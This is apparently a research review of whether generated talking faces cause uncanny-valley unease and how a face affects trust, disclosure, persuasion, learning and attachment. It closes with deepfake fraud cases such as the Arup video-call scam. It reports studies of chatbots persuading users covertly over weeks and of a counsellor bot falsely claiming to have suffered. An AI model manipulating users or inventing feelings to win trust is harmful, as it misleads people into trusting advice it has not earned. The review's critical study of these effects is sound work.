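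The team argues that scales of liking understate the nonhuman side, because even a creepy android seems more familiar and lifelike than a mechanical robot. They recommend asking about eeriness instead. This is reasonable, since Mori described eeriness, but choosing measures partly because they produce larger effects makes the hypothesis easier to confirm.

Several details weaken the case. Nearly all the variation among the results came from real differences between studies and measures, and only about 1% from chance in who took part, so the average is a poor guide to how people will react to any particular kind of figure. Only three of the studies comparing existing robots and characters used standardised pictures. Their average effect was 0.82, with an interval of −0.12 to 1.77, so the true effect could be anything from nothing to very large. Changing the proportions of a face had the largest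 effect, 1.46, but swapping in features from another kind of face, the usual way to create a mismatch, had no significant effect. That is hard to reconcile with the four out of four in Kätsyri and colleagues' review. A likely reason is that few studies have used the technique.

MacDorman co-translated Mori's essay and co-wrote both the experiments on mismatch and the meta-analysis. Mathur's studies come from a different team, so their agreement that a valley exists is more valuable.

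### What brain recordings add

In *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks*, Fitzpatrick, Byrne and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of the uncanny valley in electrical signals recorded from the scalp. In one experiment, 29 people saw photographs of humans, androids and mechanical robots. In another, 30 people saw real faces, Halloween masks and silicone masks realistic enough to pass for skin. They pressed a button to say whether each picture showed a real human face.

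Ordinary comparisons of the signals found no convincing difference between real faces and either androids or silicone masks. The researchers then trained a program to predict which kind of picture a person was seeing from the pattern across all the electrodes. It distinguished humans from androids with up to 62% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and real faces from silicone masks with up to 76%. Accuracy was highest about 100 to 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared and again at around 600 milliseconds.

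Fitzpatrick and colleagues attribute the early signal to simple visual differences between the pictures and suggest that the later one may reflect unease. But people in the android experiment took about 800 milliseconds to answer, so at 600 milliseconds, when the later signal appeared, they were probably deciding which button to press. The researchers did not test whether the signal was stronger for the pictures that people found most unsettling. The program was also much better at telling Halloween masks from real faces, with up to 97% accuracy, than at telling silicone masks from real faces. Yet people rated the Halloween masks slightly less uncanny (4.3 against 4.5 out of 7), so a signal that separates two kinds of picture does not necessarily indicate discomfort.

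Earlier brain research by Ayse Saygin and colleagues bears more directly on violated expectations. They showed people films of a human, an android and a mechanical robot performing the same actions. Brain areas that deal with actions responded most distinctively to the android, which looked human but moved like a machine. This fits the idea that the brain expects a human-looking body to move like a human, but it doesn't show that the viewers felt uneasy.

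*A stimulus exposure of 50 ms elicits the uncanny valley effect* (2024) reports that the effect occurs even when people see a face for only a twentieth of a second, so they probably don't need to study a face for faults before it bothers them. However, a brief exposure limits only what they see, and they can keep thinking about the face before they rate it.

### If the technology gets across

Mori's curve rises to a second peak for faces that look fully human, so it predicts that people would be comfortable with a generated face they couldn't tell from a real one. The rival view, that liking simply rises with realism, predicts the same thing. People's comfort with such a face is therefore not evidence for or against the uncanny valley.

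The useful evidence is in the steps before that. Researchers could show the same people a cartoonish face, a face from an older generator and a face from the best current one in one session. If people found the older generator's face eerier than the other two, that would support a valley. If they liked the cartoonish face least and the current generator's face most, and the cartoonish face was plainly artificial, that would count against it. Ratings collected years apart would be harder to interpret, because people may get used to generated faces while the faces improve.

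According to MacDorman (2025), in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, Mori also holds that androids cannot become indistinguishable from people. This is a separate claim, and better technology could refute it. Synthetic still images of faces can already pass as photographs, but an android has a harder task because it must also seem human when someone shakes its hand.

A face that looked and moved exactly like a healthy person's would also help to choose among the explanations. Unease caused by mismatched features, violated expectations about movement, or a resemblance to disease should disappear, but unease caused by sensing a mind in a machine could remain for anyone who knows that a machine is behind the face. Mori's prosthetic hand suggests this is possible, because it becomes eerie when someone realises it is artificial. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same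 flawless face and telling only half of them that it belongs to a chatbot. If only that half felt uneasy, improving the picture further would not remove the unease.

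## Do generated talking faces unsettle the people who watch them?

Some people find generated talking faces creepy, but the few studies on this differ on how common the reaction is. Patients who talked to a realistic copy of their surgeon reported almost no unease, while students who talked to a virtual doctor built in a game engine gave it middling scores for eeriness. Most of these studies had 50 participants or fewer, and they used different questionnaires, so their averages can't be compared directly. The studies are more useful as clues to what makes a talking face unsettling.

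### Do cartoon faces avoid the problem?

Mori advised designers to make figures that are plainly artificial, and the team behind VTutor reasoned similarly. VTutor is free software that adds an animated tutor to a website. Its lip-sync program chooses mouth shapes for an anime-style character. In *VTutor*, the developers say this style reduces the uncanny valley effect.

To test their tutor, they compared it with SadTalker. Fifty people aged 20 to 50 watched a video of each, side by side, labelled only "Agent A" and "Agent B". Half saw VTutor on the left and half saw it on the right. VTutor was the favourite of 36 participants and SadTalker of 14, a split that would rarely happen by chance. Participants also rated both agents from 1 to 7:

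| | VTutor | SadTalker |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 5.00 | 3.62 |
| Face and lips match the sound | 4.58 | 3.66 |
| Naturalness | 4.12 | 3.10 |
| Emotional expression | 4.38 | 3.30 |
| Lips move in step with the rest of the face | 4.56 | 3.64 |

The study had no eeriness scale, so the evidence of unease comes from written comments. The developers list five participants who described SadTalker's version with words such as "unsettling", "creepy" or "weird". They also list two of the five among those who found VTutor's expressions weird or unnatural.

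These results don't support the claim about style, because both agents were cartoons. The developers gave SadTalker a picture of the same anime character so that differences in looks wouldn't affect the ratings. The experiment therefore compared two ways of animating one drawing. Some people found SadTalker's version creepy, which, if anything, suggests that a cartoon can be unsettling when it moves badly.

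SadTalker was also a weak system to compare against. Its developers trained it on footage of real people, so it was poorly suited to animating a drawing, and it was already two years old.

The developers also used a statistical test meant for two separate groups of people, although each participant rated both agents. That test can exaggerate a difference if people rate one agent lower because they liked the other, which is plausible when the two are side by side. The mistake doesn't affect the 36-to-14 count, which is good evidence that viewers preferred VTutor's animation.

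*I don't like my avatar* (Liu, Haque and Yumak, 2025) compared realistic and cartoonish avatars of the same people. The participants were 22 university students and staff, who came in pairs that already knew each other. A phone recorded each person's face for a minute or two while they answered their partner's questions. The researchers then made two 3D characters of each person, a realistic one with MetaHuman and a cartoonish one with Ready Player Me, and animated both with the recorded expressions and voice. Each participant watched six videos, showing themselves, their partner and a stranger in both styles.

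Participants found the realistic characters eerier and less appealing than the cartoons, but they also found the realistic ones easier to recognise and felt more as if they were with a real person. A designer who chooses a cartoon to avoid unease therefore loses some of those advantages.

The two styles differed in movement as well as looks. The realistic characters used more detailed facial recordings, and some jittered until the researchers corrected them by hand. The characters also had stock hairstyles and skin that lacked fine detail, faults that a system that works directly from a photograph may not share. In earlier research by Darragh Higgins and colleagues, more realistic MetaHuman characters seemed less eerie, but those characters were strangers to the viewers.

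### A surgeon's double and a virtual doctor

The lowest eeriness scores come from a realistic avatar. *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a plastic surgeon's talking avatar with 30 of his patients at the Mayo Clinic in Florida. The researchers made the avatar with HeyGen's software, using photographs of the surgeon and a 15-second recording of his voice. Patients asked questions aloud about recovering from an operation. A language model identified the topic, and the program played a suitable clip from a set made in advance, so patients saw none of the faults that come from generating a face live.

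Patients rated five statements about eeriness from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the average was 1.57. Nobody agreed that the avatar was eerie, strange or unsettling, and that statement scored 1.53. The statement about feeling uncomfortable scored 1.40. Those about strange mouth movements and a distorted or uneven face scored slightly higher, at 1.63 and 1.73.

The researchers had told the patients that the avatar was AI, and only 23% found it hard to tell whether it was human, so its good scores did not come from fooling people. Some patients noticed small glitches in the face, slightly unnatural eyes and jerky movements at the end of an answer, but did not find them creepy.

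Haider and colleagues conclude that the avatar avoided the uncanny valley, but their study was an easy test. Patients spent three or four minutes with the avatar, received $100, and may have been reluctant to call an avatar of their own surgeon creepy. The study also had no comparison group, such as patients who watched a real video of the surgeon or an avatar of a doctor they had never met.

Zhang, Wang and Peng (2026), in *Human-like, Animal-like, or Object-like?*, found more eeriness with a cruder face and longer conversations. They used the game engine Unreal Engine 4 to build three virtual doctors (a woman, a cat, and a ball with eyes and hands), all running the same language model. Forty-two students at Chinese universities talked to each doctor for 15 to 20 minutes about stress and emotional well-being.

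The woman scored 3.14 out of 5 for eeriness and 2.87 for human-likeness. Students who found her eerier tended to rate her slightly lower on how emotionally supportive she seemed (a correlation of −0.19), how competent she seemed (−0.19) and how present she felt (−0.11), but none of these correlations was statistically significant. A correlation of −0.19 means that eeriness accounted for less than 4% of the variation in the other rating.

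Zhang and colleagues see no strong evidence here for an uncanny valley effect, and suggest that the woman may not have been realistic enough to cause one. But a weak link between eeriness and experience doesn't mean that people felt no eeriness, and the average of 3.14 is slightly above the middle of the scale. The study was also too small to rule out a real link. With 42 people, a measured correlation of −0.19 is compatible with a true value from about −0.47 to 0.12.

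Students rated the cat highest on all six measures of their experience. On satisfaction, the cat scored 3.49, the woman 2.88 and the ball 2.61. Eeriness might explain the gap between the woman and the cat, but the researchers used the eeriness questionnaire only for the woman. Eye tracking showed that students were slower to look at her face than at the cat's. The researchers interpret this as possible hesitation, but a cat working as a doctor may have caught students' attention sooner.

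### Movement, gaze and voice

A generated face seems less convincing as a person who cares when its expressions are badly timed. *Photorealistic avatars can help to improve treatment outcome expectations* (Bauermann and Rief, 2026) tested such a face on 484 people, far more than any study above. Participants imagined having symptoms of depression and watched two short videos of a therapist. Each video showed either the real woman or a HeyGen replica of her, and participants read beforehand which one they would see. The replica repeated the same expressions and hand gestures, and its expressions were unrelated to what it said.

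After the first video, the two groups that saw the real therapist rated her empathy at 4.91 and 5.06 out of 7, while the two groups that saw the replica rated it at 4.28 and 4.17. The replica's random expressions are a plausible reason for the lower ratings, since people judge sympathy partly by whether a face responds to what is being said. But the viewers also knew which videos were AI, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. It also didn't measure eeriness, and a face can seem unsympathetic without being creepy.

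Bauermann and Rief report that the replica seemed as warm as the real therapist, but their published averages cast doubt on this. Two groups saw the same first video of the real therapist, yet rated her warmth at 3.96 and 3.27 out of 5. With almost 120 people in each group, that gap is far too large to be chance. The ratings fit the second video much better than the first, so participants may have rated warmth at the end. If so, they found the replica less warm.

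The evidence on lip movement is indirect. VTutor's viewers preferred the agent whose lips matched the sound better, but that agent also scored higher on everything else. The evidence on gaze is weaker still. One of the surgeon's patients commented on the eyes, but none of these studies varied where or when an avatar looked to test whether this made people uneasy.

A voice can differ from a face in how human it seems, or it can sound like the wrong person. In a 2011 experiment, Wade Mitchell, Karl MacDorman and colleagues found that a robot with a human voice and a human with a synthetic voice both seemed eerier than matched pairs. The surgeon's avatar had a realistic face and voice, but only 70% of patients thought the voice matched, and one wrote that it "Didn't sound like my surgeon". Eeriness stayed low, so a slightly wrong voice may make a copy less faithful without making it creepy.

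Liu and colleagues' cartoons had real human voices, a mismatch of the kind Mitchell and colleagues found to be eerie. Participants still found the cartoons less eerie than the realistic characters. People are used to cartoons with human voices in films, so a mismatch may matter less when viewers expect it.

### Does it help to know the person?

Haider and colleagues credit the low eeriness scores to the patients' familiarity with the surgeon. That is possible, but all 30 patients knew him, so the study can't show what effect familiarity had.

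Liu and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar faces. Participants found their own doubles the eeriest, their partners' next, and strangers' the least eerie, but only the difference between their own double and a stranger's was statistically reliable. The likely reason is that people can tell a double's features are wrong only if they know the real face, and they know their own best.

Courtney Goffney, the actress behind Emma, had a similar reaction when she tried the avatar. She told Skinner it was "so uncanny", like a mirror that didn't copy her movements. Emma moves well enough to impress strangers, but seeing your own likeness move independently might be disturbing even if every detail were right.

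When the face is someone else's, familiarity with it may do little harm. In Bauermann and Rief's experiment, people who saw the real therapist and then the replica rated their working relationship with her lower after the second video (41.5, down from 45.5, on a scale from 12 to 60). The researchers suggest that the replica suffered by comparison. But people who saw the replica both times also ended at 41.5, so seeing the real woman first doesn't seem to have lowered the replica's final score. Two short videos are a weak substitute for years of knowing someone, though. A better test would show the surgeon's avatar both to his own patients and to another surgeon's patients.

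### Longer exposure and knowing that it is AI

Spending longer with a face could reduce unease, because people get used to it, or increase it, because they have more time to notice repeated gestures. Jakub Złotowski and colleagues (2015) found that robots seemed less eerie after people had met them several times, whether the robots looked human or mechanical. Nasser Oesterreich and colleagues found that more people spotted computer-made faces as they saw more of them, which supports the second idea, although spotting a fake does not have to be unpleasant.

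The studies of talking faces don't settle the matter. Bauermann and Rief's two videos lasted about two and a half minutes in total, and Zhang and colleagues' conversations, though longer, took place in a single session. None of these studies followed people who talk to the same avatar every day, as some users of companion avatars do.

Knowing that a face is AI might also add to the unease, as the misplaced-mind explanation predicts. The surgeon's patients and the therapist's viewers all knew when they were watching an avatar. Neither study included people who believed the same avatar was real, so neither can show whether knowing calmed or bothered people. Among the surgeon's 30 patients, the 60% who had seen deepfakes before rated the avatar 5% to 10% better than the others did, but in a group that small the difference could easily be chance.

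Unease and trust are also separate reactions. The review *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) deals with how one affects the other.

### Do autistic people react differently?

Waters (2025), in *Uncanny or Not?*, suggests that autistic people may find generated faces less unsettling than other people do, and sometimes less unsettling than real faces. The evidence is 57 comments written on a Reddit forum about autism between 2020 and 2024, which Waters chose from 180 relevant ones because they were detailed and personal. Waters did not show faces to anyone as part of the study.

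Waters reports that 3.5% of participants (two comments out of 57) described discomfort specific to AI-generated content. Another 14 comments (24.6%) described the usual uncanny effect, and in eight (14%) the commenters said they were immune. Waters describes the other 75.4% as having atypical responses, but that includes everyone who didn't describe the usual effect, even those who only made general remarks. The paper also attributes the same comment to different participants in different places, which makes the counts less reliable.

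These figures reflect what some people chose to write about, so they can't show how common discomfort is among autistic people. One commenter wrote that they had never felt the uncanny valley effect until they came across an AI-generated video.

Waters cites better evidence from a small experiment, in which Shuyuan Feng and colleagues showed 26 autistic and 26 non-autistic children, aged five to eight, faces that varied in realism and eye size. The non-autistic children showed an uncanny valley effect, and the autistic children did not. The faces were still pictures, so the experiment didn't test how autistic children react to talking faces.

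### The public reaction to Emma

Emma let a much larger audience talk live with a generated face. Nuance Labs says the first people who talked to the avatar told the company, often "in the same breath", that it was amazing and a little unsettling. The company doesn't say how many people it asked or what bothered them.

In early December, a clip of Emma malfunctioning spread widely. Ameesha S's *AI Chatbot 'Emma' Breaks Into Eerie Laughter* (2026) describes a woman asking Emma to say the letter "A" 100 times. Emma resisted at first, then complied, and the repeated letter turned into unintelligible words and a distorted laugh. IBTimes UK's *AI Avatar 'Emma' Melts Down Into Screams and Laughter* (2026) also reports sounds resembling screams and laughter. Many viewers compared the clip to a horror film. Foley's *A new way to detect AI bots is freaking people out* (2026) reports that by 4 December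 people were sharing the request as a way to test whether they were talking to an AI.

The clip shows that a breakdown can frighten people, but it is weak evidence of how they react to normal conversations with Emma. Someone set out to provoke a fault, and the strangest result then spread on social media. The voice was also a large part of what disturbed people, so the clip doesn't show how eerie the face was on its own.

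Some of the unease came mainly from what Emma said, not how it looked. In the same video, Emma asked, "What do I get out of this?" *Emma AI Is Creepy as Hell. People Keep Talking to it Anyway* (Courquet-Lesaulnier, 2026) reports that this question freaked people out, as did the twisting eyes and lurching voice. The streamer Kai Cenat jokingly called Emma a "demon" after it described his hoodie through his camera and guessed his favourite musician. Both reactions fit the misplaced-mind explanation better than the idea that viewers had noticed a flaw in the face.

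Other critics objected to who Emma looked like. Goffney is Black, and *Critics Call Nuance Labs' AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface* (Hill, 2026) reports complaints about a company using a Black woman's image, expressions and mannerisms for an AI product. Courquet-Lesaulnier makes that objection and calls Emma creepy in the same essay. A count of negative posts about Emma would therefore mix complaints about eeriness with objections that would remain if the avatar were flawless.

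Unease did not keep people away. Nuance Labs says people had more than a million conversations with Emma and a second avatar, Nora, in the first two weeks. This figure doesn't show how many people took part, how long they stayed or whether they came back. Some probably came because they had heard Emma was creepy.

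## Does a human face change how users trust and treat a chatbot?

People who called Emma creepy kept talking to it, so a face can unsettle users without driving them away. A face could also lead users to trust a chatbot more than its answers deserve. Studies of trust, private disclosures, persuasion, learning and attachment suggest that a face changes what people say they feel more than what they do. Few of these studies isolate the effect of the face, because they usually compare a chatbot that has a face and speaks with one that only uses text.

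### Social habits with machines

In 1994 Clifford Nass and colleagues reported that people are polite to computers. Participants who had just worked with a computer rated it more highly when they gave the rating on that computer than on a different one, much as people soften criticism when they give it in person. This work led to the theory that "computers are social actors", which says that people apply social rules out of habit to a machine that uses language or takes turns, even though they know what it is. Nass's computers had no faces, so a face isn't necessary for the effect.

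A human face may increase a chatbot's social presence, which *The impact of social presence on perceived learning performance in online education* describes as the sense that someone is really there and connected to you, even though you are communicating through a device. In S. Shyam Sundar's MAIN model (2008), which explains how people judge what they see on screens, people also use human-like cues, such as a face, as a shortcut for judging credibility. A user who takes that shortcut may check the chatbot's answers less carefully.

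Some research teams leave faces out of their experiments because a face might influence participants. InterviewBot, which interviews people aloud, has no avatar because its developers wanted to avoid social pressure, according to *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026). *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) had people in virtual-reality headsets argue with a chatbot that was voice-only because a face might have affected how they judged the conversation.

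*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (February 2026) argues that text chatbots win trust because they have no face. It says people feel safe and comfortable enough in a plain chat window to confide in it, although nobody behind it is accountable to them. It also notes that companies seemed reluctant to add faces, but Google and Meta have since done so.

### Does eeriness cost trust?

*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, by Ahdiyeh Alipour, Tilo Hartmann and Maryam Alimardani, is the first systematic review of how the uncanny valley affects trust. They searched seven databases in October 2024 and included 53 studies of robots, virtual people, chatbots and voice assistants. Of these, 41 tested whether uncanny reactions affected trust or something close to it. Seventeen found a direct effect, generally lower trust. Twenty-four, including ten of those 17, found an effect that was indirect or depended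 on something else, such as the user's age or the agent's task. The remaining ten found no effect.

The results varied with the way researchers measured trust:

| What participants reported or did | Studies that tested the link | Studies that found a direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trust or trustworthiness | 17 | 11 |
| Related judgements, such as competence or credibility | 7 | 1 |
| Intentions, such as using the agent again or taking its advice | 17 | 5 |

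People who find an agent eerie often say they trust it less, but fewer studies show that they expect to act differently. Only seven of the 53 studies recorded decisions, such as how much money people entrusted to a robot in a game. The other 46 relied on what participants said. In 42 studies, participants only looked at an agent or read about it, and none of the 53 recorded whether people acted on their trust during a live exchange. Alipour and her co-authors also accepted each team's claim to have found an uncanny valley, though earlier sections give reason to doubt those claims.

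The effect of a humanlike appearance on trust can depend on how trust is measured. In an experiment by Philipp Kulms and Stefan Kopp (2019), described in the review, people reported more trust in an agent that looked more human, but whether they took its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was.

Results were similar for medical advice. In 2021 Zhengyan Dai and Karl MacDorman had 441 people consult a virtual doctor, whose appearance ranged from a cartoon to real video. People found the 3D-animated versions eerier than the cartoon or the real video, but eeriness did not significantly affect how competent the doctor seemed or whether people intended to follow the advice. A friendly tone, empathy and eye contact made people more willing to follow the advice.

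William Weisman and Jorge Peña's 2021 experiment is the review's closest match to a face made from a photograph. They showed each participant a talking head with their own face. The double lowered trust in AI-generated messages only indirectly, by making people uneasy.

Visible flaws can also reduce trust in a video. In *Psychological mechanisms linking AI hallucinations to user trust and behavioral intentions*, Liu, Sun and Xiao (2026) showed 408 people AI-generated videos with few, some or many visual faults, such as distorted shapes and jerky movement. The more faults a video had, the eerier and less realistic it seemed. Realism predicted trust more strongly than eeriness did, so looking fake may reduce trust more than looking creepy. The study measured trust in videos, though, and a user can think a chatbot's face looks fake and still believe its answer.

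### A counsellor that claims to have suffered

A chatbot can seem human through its appearance and the feelings it claims to have. Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, tested the two together. They gave 193 Korean university students a short text session with an AI counsellor called Cure about academic stress, relationships and time management. Half saw a stock photograph of a woman beside the messages, and half saw a faceless robotic device.

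The counsellor gave equivalent information in three ways. One version presented it as plain fact. Another told a painful story that Cure had heard from someone else during its counselling work, which the researchers called low self-disclosure. In the third, high self-disclosure, Cure described the painful experience as its own and talked about its feelings. Students then rated how close they felt to Cure, from 1 to 7:

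| Counsellor's appearance | Plain facts | Someone else's painful story | Its own painful story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-like | 3.25 | 4.21 | 3.45 |
| Human-like | 2.90 | 3.35 | 4.11 |

Students felt closest to the human-like counsellor, a woman, when Cure claimed to have feelings, and closest to the machine-like one when it stopped short of that. Trust followed a similar but weaker pattern. It rose from 3.19 with plain facts to 4.26 with the personal story for the human-like counsellor. For the machine-like one, it went from 4.12 to 4.37 and then down to 3.60, but these differences were too small to be reliable.

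The photograph alone did not increase trust. When given plain facts, students trusted the machine-like counsellor more, and across all three versions appearance made no reliable difference. But a false claim to have suffered raised the woman's trust score by about one point, although the information was no better. The trust questions asked about Cure's ability, such as its skill at dealing with psychological problems, so this is unusually direct evidence that a human face can help a chatbot gain trust it hasn't earned. Jang and colleagues warn that a human look may make baseless claims of emotion seem credible.

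They attribute the machine's decline to people's expectation that machines don't feel, which a robot contradicts by describing its own pain. Students didn't find the personal story inappropriate from either counsellor, which rules out simple embarrassment. Plausibility could also explain the peak, because a machine really could have heard someone else's story.

The researchers removed 21 people from the group that saw the machine tell someone else's story, after a suspicious burst of responses. The machine's peak came from that group, so the peak is less certain than the human-like counsellor's rise. The experiment also used still pictures and prewritten replies, and it did not measure eeriness.

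Every group saw a picture of the counsellor, although most people use chatbots that have none. Without a picture, users may imagine a human partner. In an earlier experiment that Jang and colleagues cite, a mildly human image produced more social presence than either a very human image or no image. A realistic face might therefore replace a more engaging one that the user would have imagined.

### Do people tell a face more about themselves?

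*Talking Surveys* (Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric, 2025) compared a photorealistic avatar with a text chatbot. Eighty British adults filled in a questionnaire about either their personality or everyday lapses of memory and attention, and an AI asked follow-up questions after some of the answers. Half spoke to a HeyGen avatar whose appearance they had chosen from six options, and half typed to a chatbot that ran on the same language model.

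The avatar's users gave replies twice as long as the chatbot's users did (29 words against 14). They also mentioned slightly more personal details per reply (1.68 against 1.32), but chance could explain that gap. However, 17% of replies to the avatar contained more than two personal details, compared with 6% of replies to the chatbot. Replies to the avatar were reliably longer only for the personality questions, and the researchers suggest that people answered more cautiously about their mental lapses.

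The experiment can't show how much of this came from the face and how much from speaking instead of typing. People talk faster than they type, and the avatar's users produced their longer answers in less time. A third group that spoke to a voice without a face would have separated the two causes. One participant suggested that the face was a drawback, saying "if I avoided looking at the screen, the conversation felt fairly natural".

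Satisfaction was about the same in both groups. Of the 40 people who tried the avatar, 18 would have preferred text, 13 wanted to stay with voice and the rest had no preference. Several complained about long pauses, and one about a head that nodded on a loop.

People who typed to ChatGPT disclosed more about themselves than people who used voice in a four-week randomised trial with about a thousand participants, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025).

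A face may even discourage people from sharing their most private information. According to Krajcovic and colleagues, Zhu and Broadbent (2025) found that human-like agents encouraged students to talk about themselves in general but made them less willing to share sensitive health information, on subjects such as tobacco use and sexual behaviour. The agent was a 3D model with fixed questions, so a modern avatar might do better. Still, the result makes sense. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* notes that in health screening some people tell a computer things more readily than they tell a human, and a computer with a human face may lose some of that advantage.

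### Does a face make a chatbot more persuasive?

Chatbots can change people's minds through text alone. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income moved 1,406 people's views 0.36 standard deviations away from their original position. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the immediate change in people's views remained a month later.

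Spoken conversations with an AI also shifted people's opinions in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), even when the AI had no instructions to persuade. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that both text and audio chatbots changed views more than a control conversation did, but the audio group had only 24 people, who could also read a transcript.

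None of these experiments included a face, so the closest evidence comes from other kinds of video. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites recent large studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. In another study, a human persuader who listened attentively on video was no more convincing than one who didn't. If real people's faces add so little, a generated face is unlikely to add much. But political messages are a narrow test, and a face might matter more to someone choosing a treatment or a loan.

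Surveys that test a single conversation may also overstate how much a chatbot changes people's views in daily life. In the eight-week experiment, people used an AI assistant for ordinary tasks while it subtly argued for a position, and their views hardly changed. Most of them didn't set out to discuss the subject, and giving the assistant a face wouldn't change that.

### Do students learn more from a talking face?

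Researchers have tested this longest in teaching, where they have been adding on-screen characters to lessons for decades. Wang, Li and Zhao (2021), in *Multimedia Learning with Animated Pedagogical Agents*, combined earlier results and found gains of 0.23 standard deviations in remembering the material and 0.45 in applying it to new problems. *Effectiveness of multimedia pedagogical agents predicted by diverse theories*, which combined 32 results from 2,104 people, found an overall gain of 0.20, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

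Those averages cover many kinds of character, and making the character more realistic doesn't reliably help:

- Changing an AI teacher's appearance or voice made no significant difference to what preschool children learned from story videos, according to *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome* (2025).
- The same paper cites a 2024 experiment in which photorealistic instructors drew more attention but made learning less efficient, perhaps because students had more to process.
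- In a comparison that *Talking Slide Avatars* (2026) describes, students found AI-generated instructors less engaging than human ones but learned about as much from them.
- *Synthetic Media in Multilingual MOOCs* (2026) reports equal test results from human-made and AI-made teaching videos among 447 people on a management course, who liked the human instructors slightly better.

The last two results show that a generated instructor can replace a filmed one with little loss in learning. They don't show whether either face helped, because no group took the lesson without one. In the management course, AI also produced the script and graphics, so the equal scores apply to the whole video, not just the instructor.

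*Synthetic relationships with Social Pedagogical Agents in education*, a review of earlier studies, found that trust and rapport with these agents generally made students more engaged but did not always improve their results. In one of those studies, students trusted a human voice and a modern synthetic voice to different degrees but learned similar amounts from both.

### Do people become more attached to a chatbot with a face?

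People become attached to AI companions that communicate mostly by text. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Much of the benefit came from feeling heard. Another study found that daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion, but the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

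The four-week ChatGPT trial tested voice but not a face. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that people who used voice were less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed for the same amount of time. But those who spent longer with a neutral-sounding voice socialised less with other people and had more problematic use than text users. So a more human channel didn't simply increase attachment, and the length of use mattered.

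In *Will you accept a virtual human as a friend?*, Lee, Chang and Chan-Olmsted (2025) had 743 South Korean Instagram users browse the posts of Rozy, a lifelike virtual influencer, for one minute. People who thought such a character would be useful and easy to talk to were more willing to accept it as a friend who could help them manage their mood, and finding it eerie did not weaken that link. However, nobody talked to Rozy, and accepting an imagined friendship is very different from forming an attachment.

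No controlled experiment appears to have given people the same companion with and without a face for several weeks, so claims that avatars will make users more dependent remain plausible guesses.

### Which is the greater danger, repulsion or misplaced trust?

A face that repels users is easier to notice and fix, because users complain and can switch to text. Unease can also fade with contact. In an experiment by Maike Paetzel and Ginevra Castellano (2019), 48 people felt less uncomfortable with a robot's face after it had introduced itself for two minutes, and rated it as more competent after playing a game with it.

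Misplaced trust is harder to see, because a person who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain. It could also grow as faces improve, and impostors exploit it. Kulms and Kopp's result is somewhat reassuring, since people judged advice by its quality whatever the agent looked like. But many people ask a chatbot because they can't tell good advice from bad themselves, and judging by quality doesn't protect them.

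*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) found that changing a chatbot's persona, with no face involved, changed how often users trusted its wrong advice. The users were community health workers in India, known as ASHAs. When the chatbot presented itself as a friend, they trusted 90% of its wrong advice in clear-cut cases. When it spoke for the health department, they trusted 9.1% of its wrong advice and still accepted 90.5% of its correct advice. The estimates are imprecise, but the gap is very large.

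The evidence therefore suggests that misplaced trust is the greater danger. A human face is one of several causes, probably not the largest, and matters less than what the chatbot claims to be. The worst combination is probably a human face, a friendly manner and invented feelings, as in Jang and colleagues' experiment.

Older people may be the most likely to trust a human-looking chatbot too readily. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2020) had 255 people rate pictures of robot faces. Trust dropped for almost-human faces among people aged 18 to 59, but among those aged 60 to 87 it kept rising as the faces looked more human. The older group therefore lacked the unease that might have made them cautious. *Personality over Precision* (2025) suggests that older adults may also question a chatbot's answers less because they have less experience with digital technology, but doesn't test this.

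Among the Indian health workers, those with less education and experience tended to follow wrong advice more often, although the researchers report this only as a pattern in the data. Teenagers are also a concern, because 12% of the 1,060 teenagers in one survey had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. The experiments on trust and disclosure described here mostly recruited adults.

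## How are talking faces used for fraud, impersonation and abuse?

Developers who give a chatbot a human face may unintentionally lead people to trust it more than they should. Criminals deliberately exploit this effect by showing victims a face they already trust or would like to trust.

Fraudsters use fake faces to pose as someone the victim knows and ask for money, or to play a person who doesn't exist in romance and investment scams. Others make a celebrity seem to recommend an investment, or use someone else's face to get past an identity check or a job interview. Outside fraud, people make politicians appear to say things they never said, and turn other people's likenesses into sexual or humiliating images.

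These uses differ in how many people they have to deceive. An impostor has to convince one person for perhaps half an hour, while a fake endorsement can make money even if it fools only a few of the people who scroll past it. A fake sexual video harms the person shown even if no viewer believes it is real.

Reports of these crimes often don't identify the software. In the cases below where investigators have described the technique, the criminals swapped faces or altered existing video rather than animating a photograph.

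### Impostors on a video call

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent fraudsters about HK$200 million (US$26 million). The South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* identified the company that May. The employee had received an email from someone posing as the chief financial officer in Britain, then joined a group video conference about "confidential transactions". According to Dezeen, the fraudsters also impersonated several other colleagues in the video. The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after raising it with headquarters.

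Police believe the fraudsters recorded the meeting in advance, although people often retell it as a live conversation with fake colleagues. According to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, the fraudsters made the recording from video clips and voice recordings of the executive downloaded from public websites. The fake executive gave the instruction without interacting with the employee, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message. Arup said the fraud had not compromised any of its internal systems.

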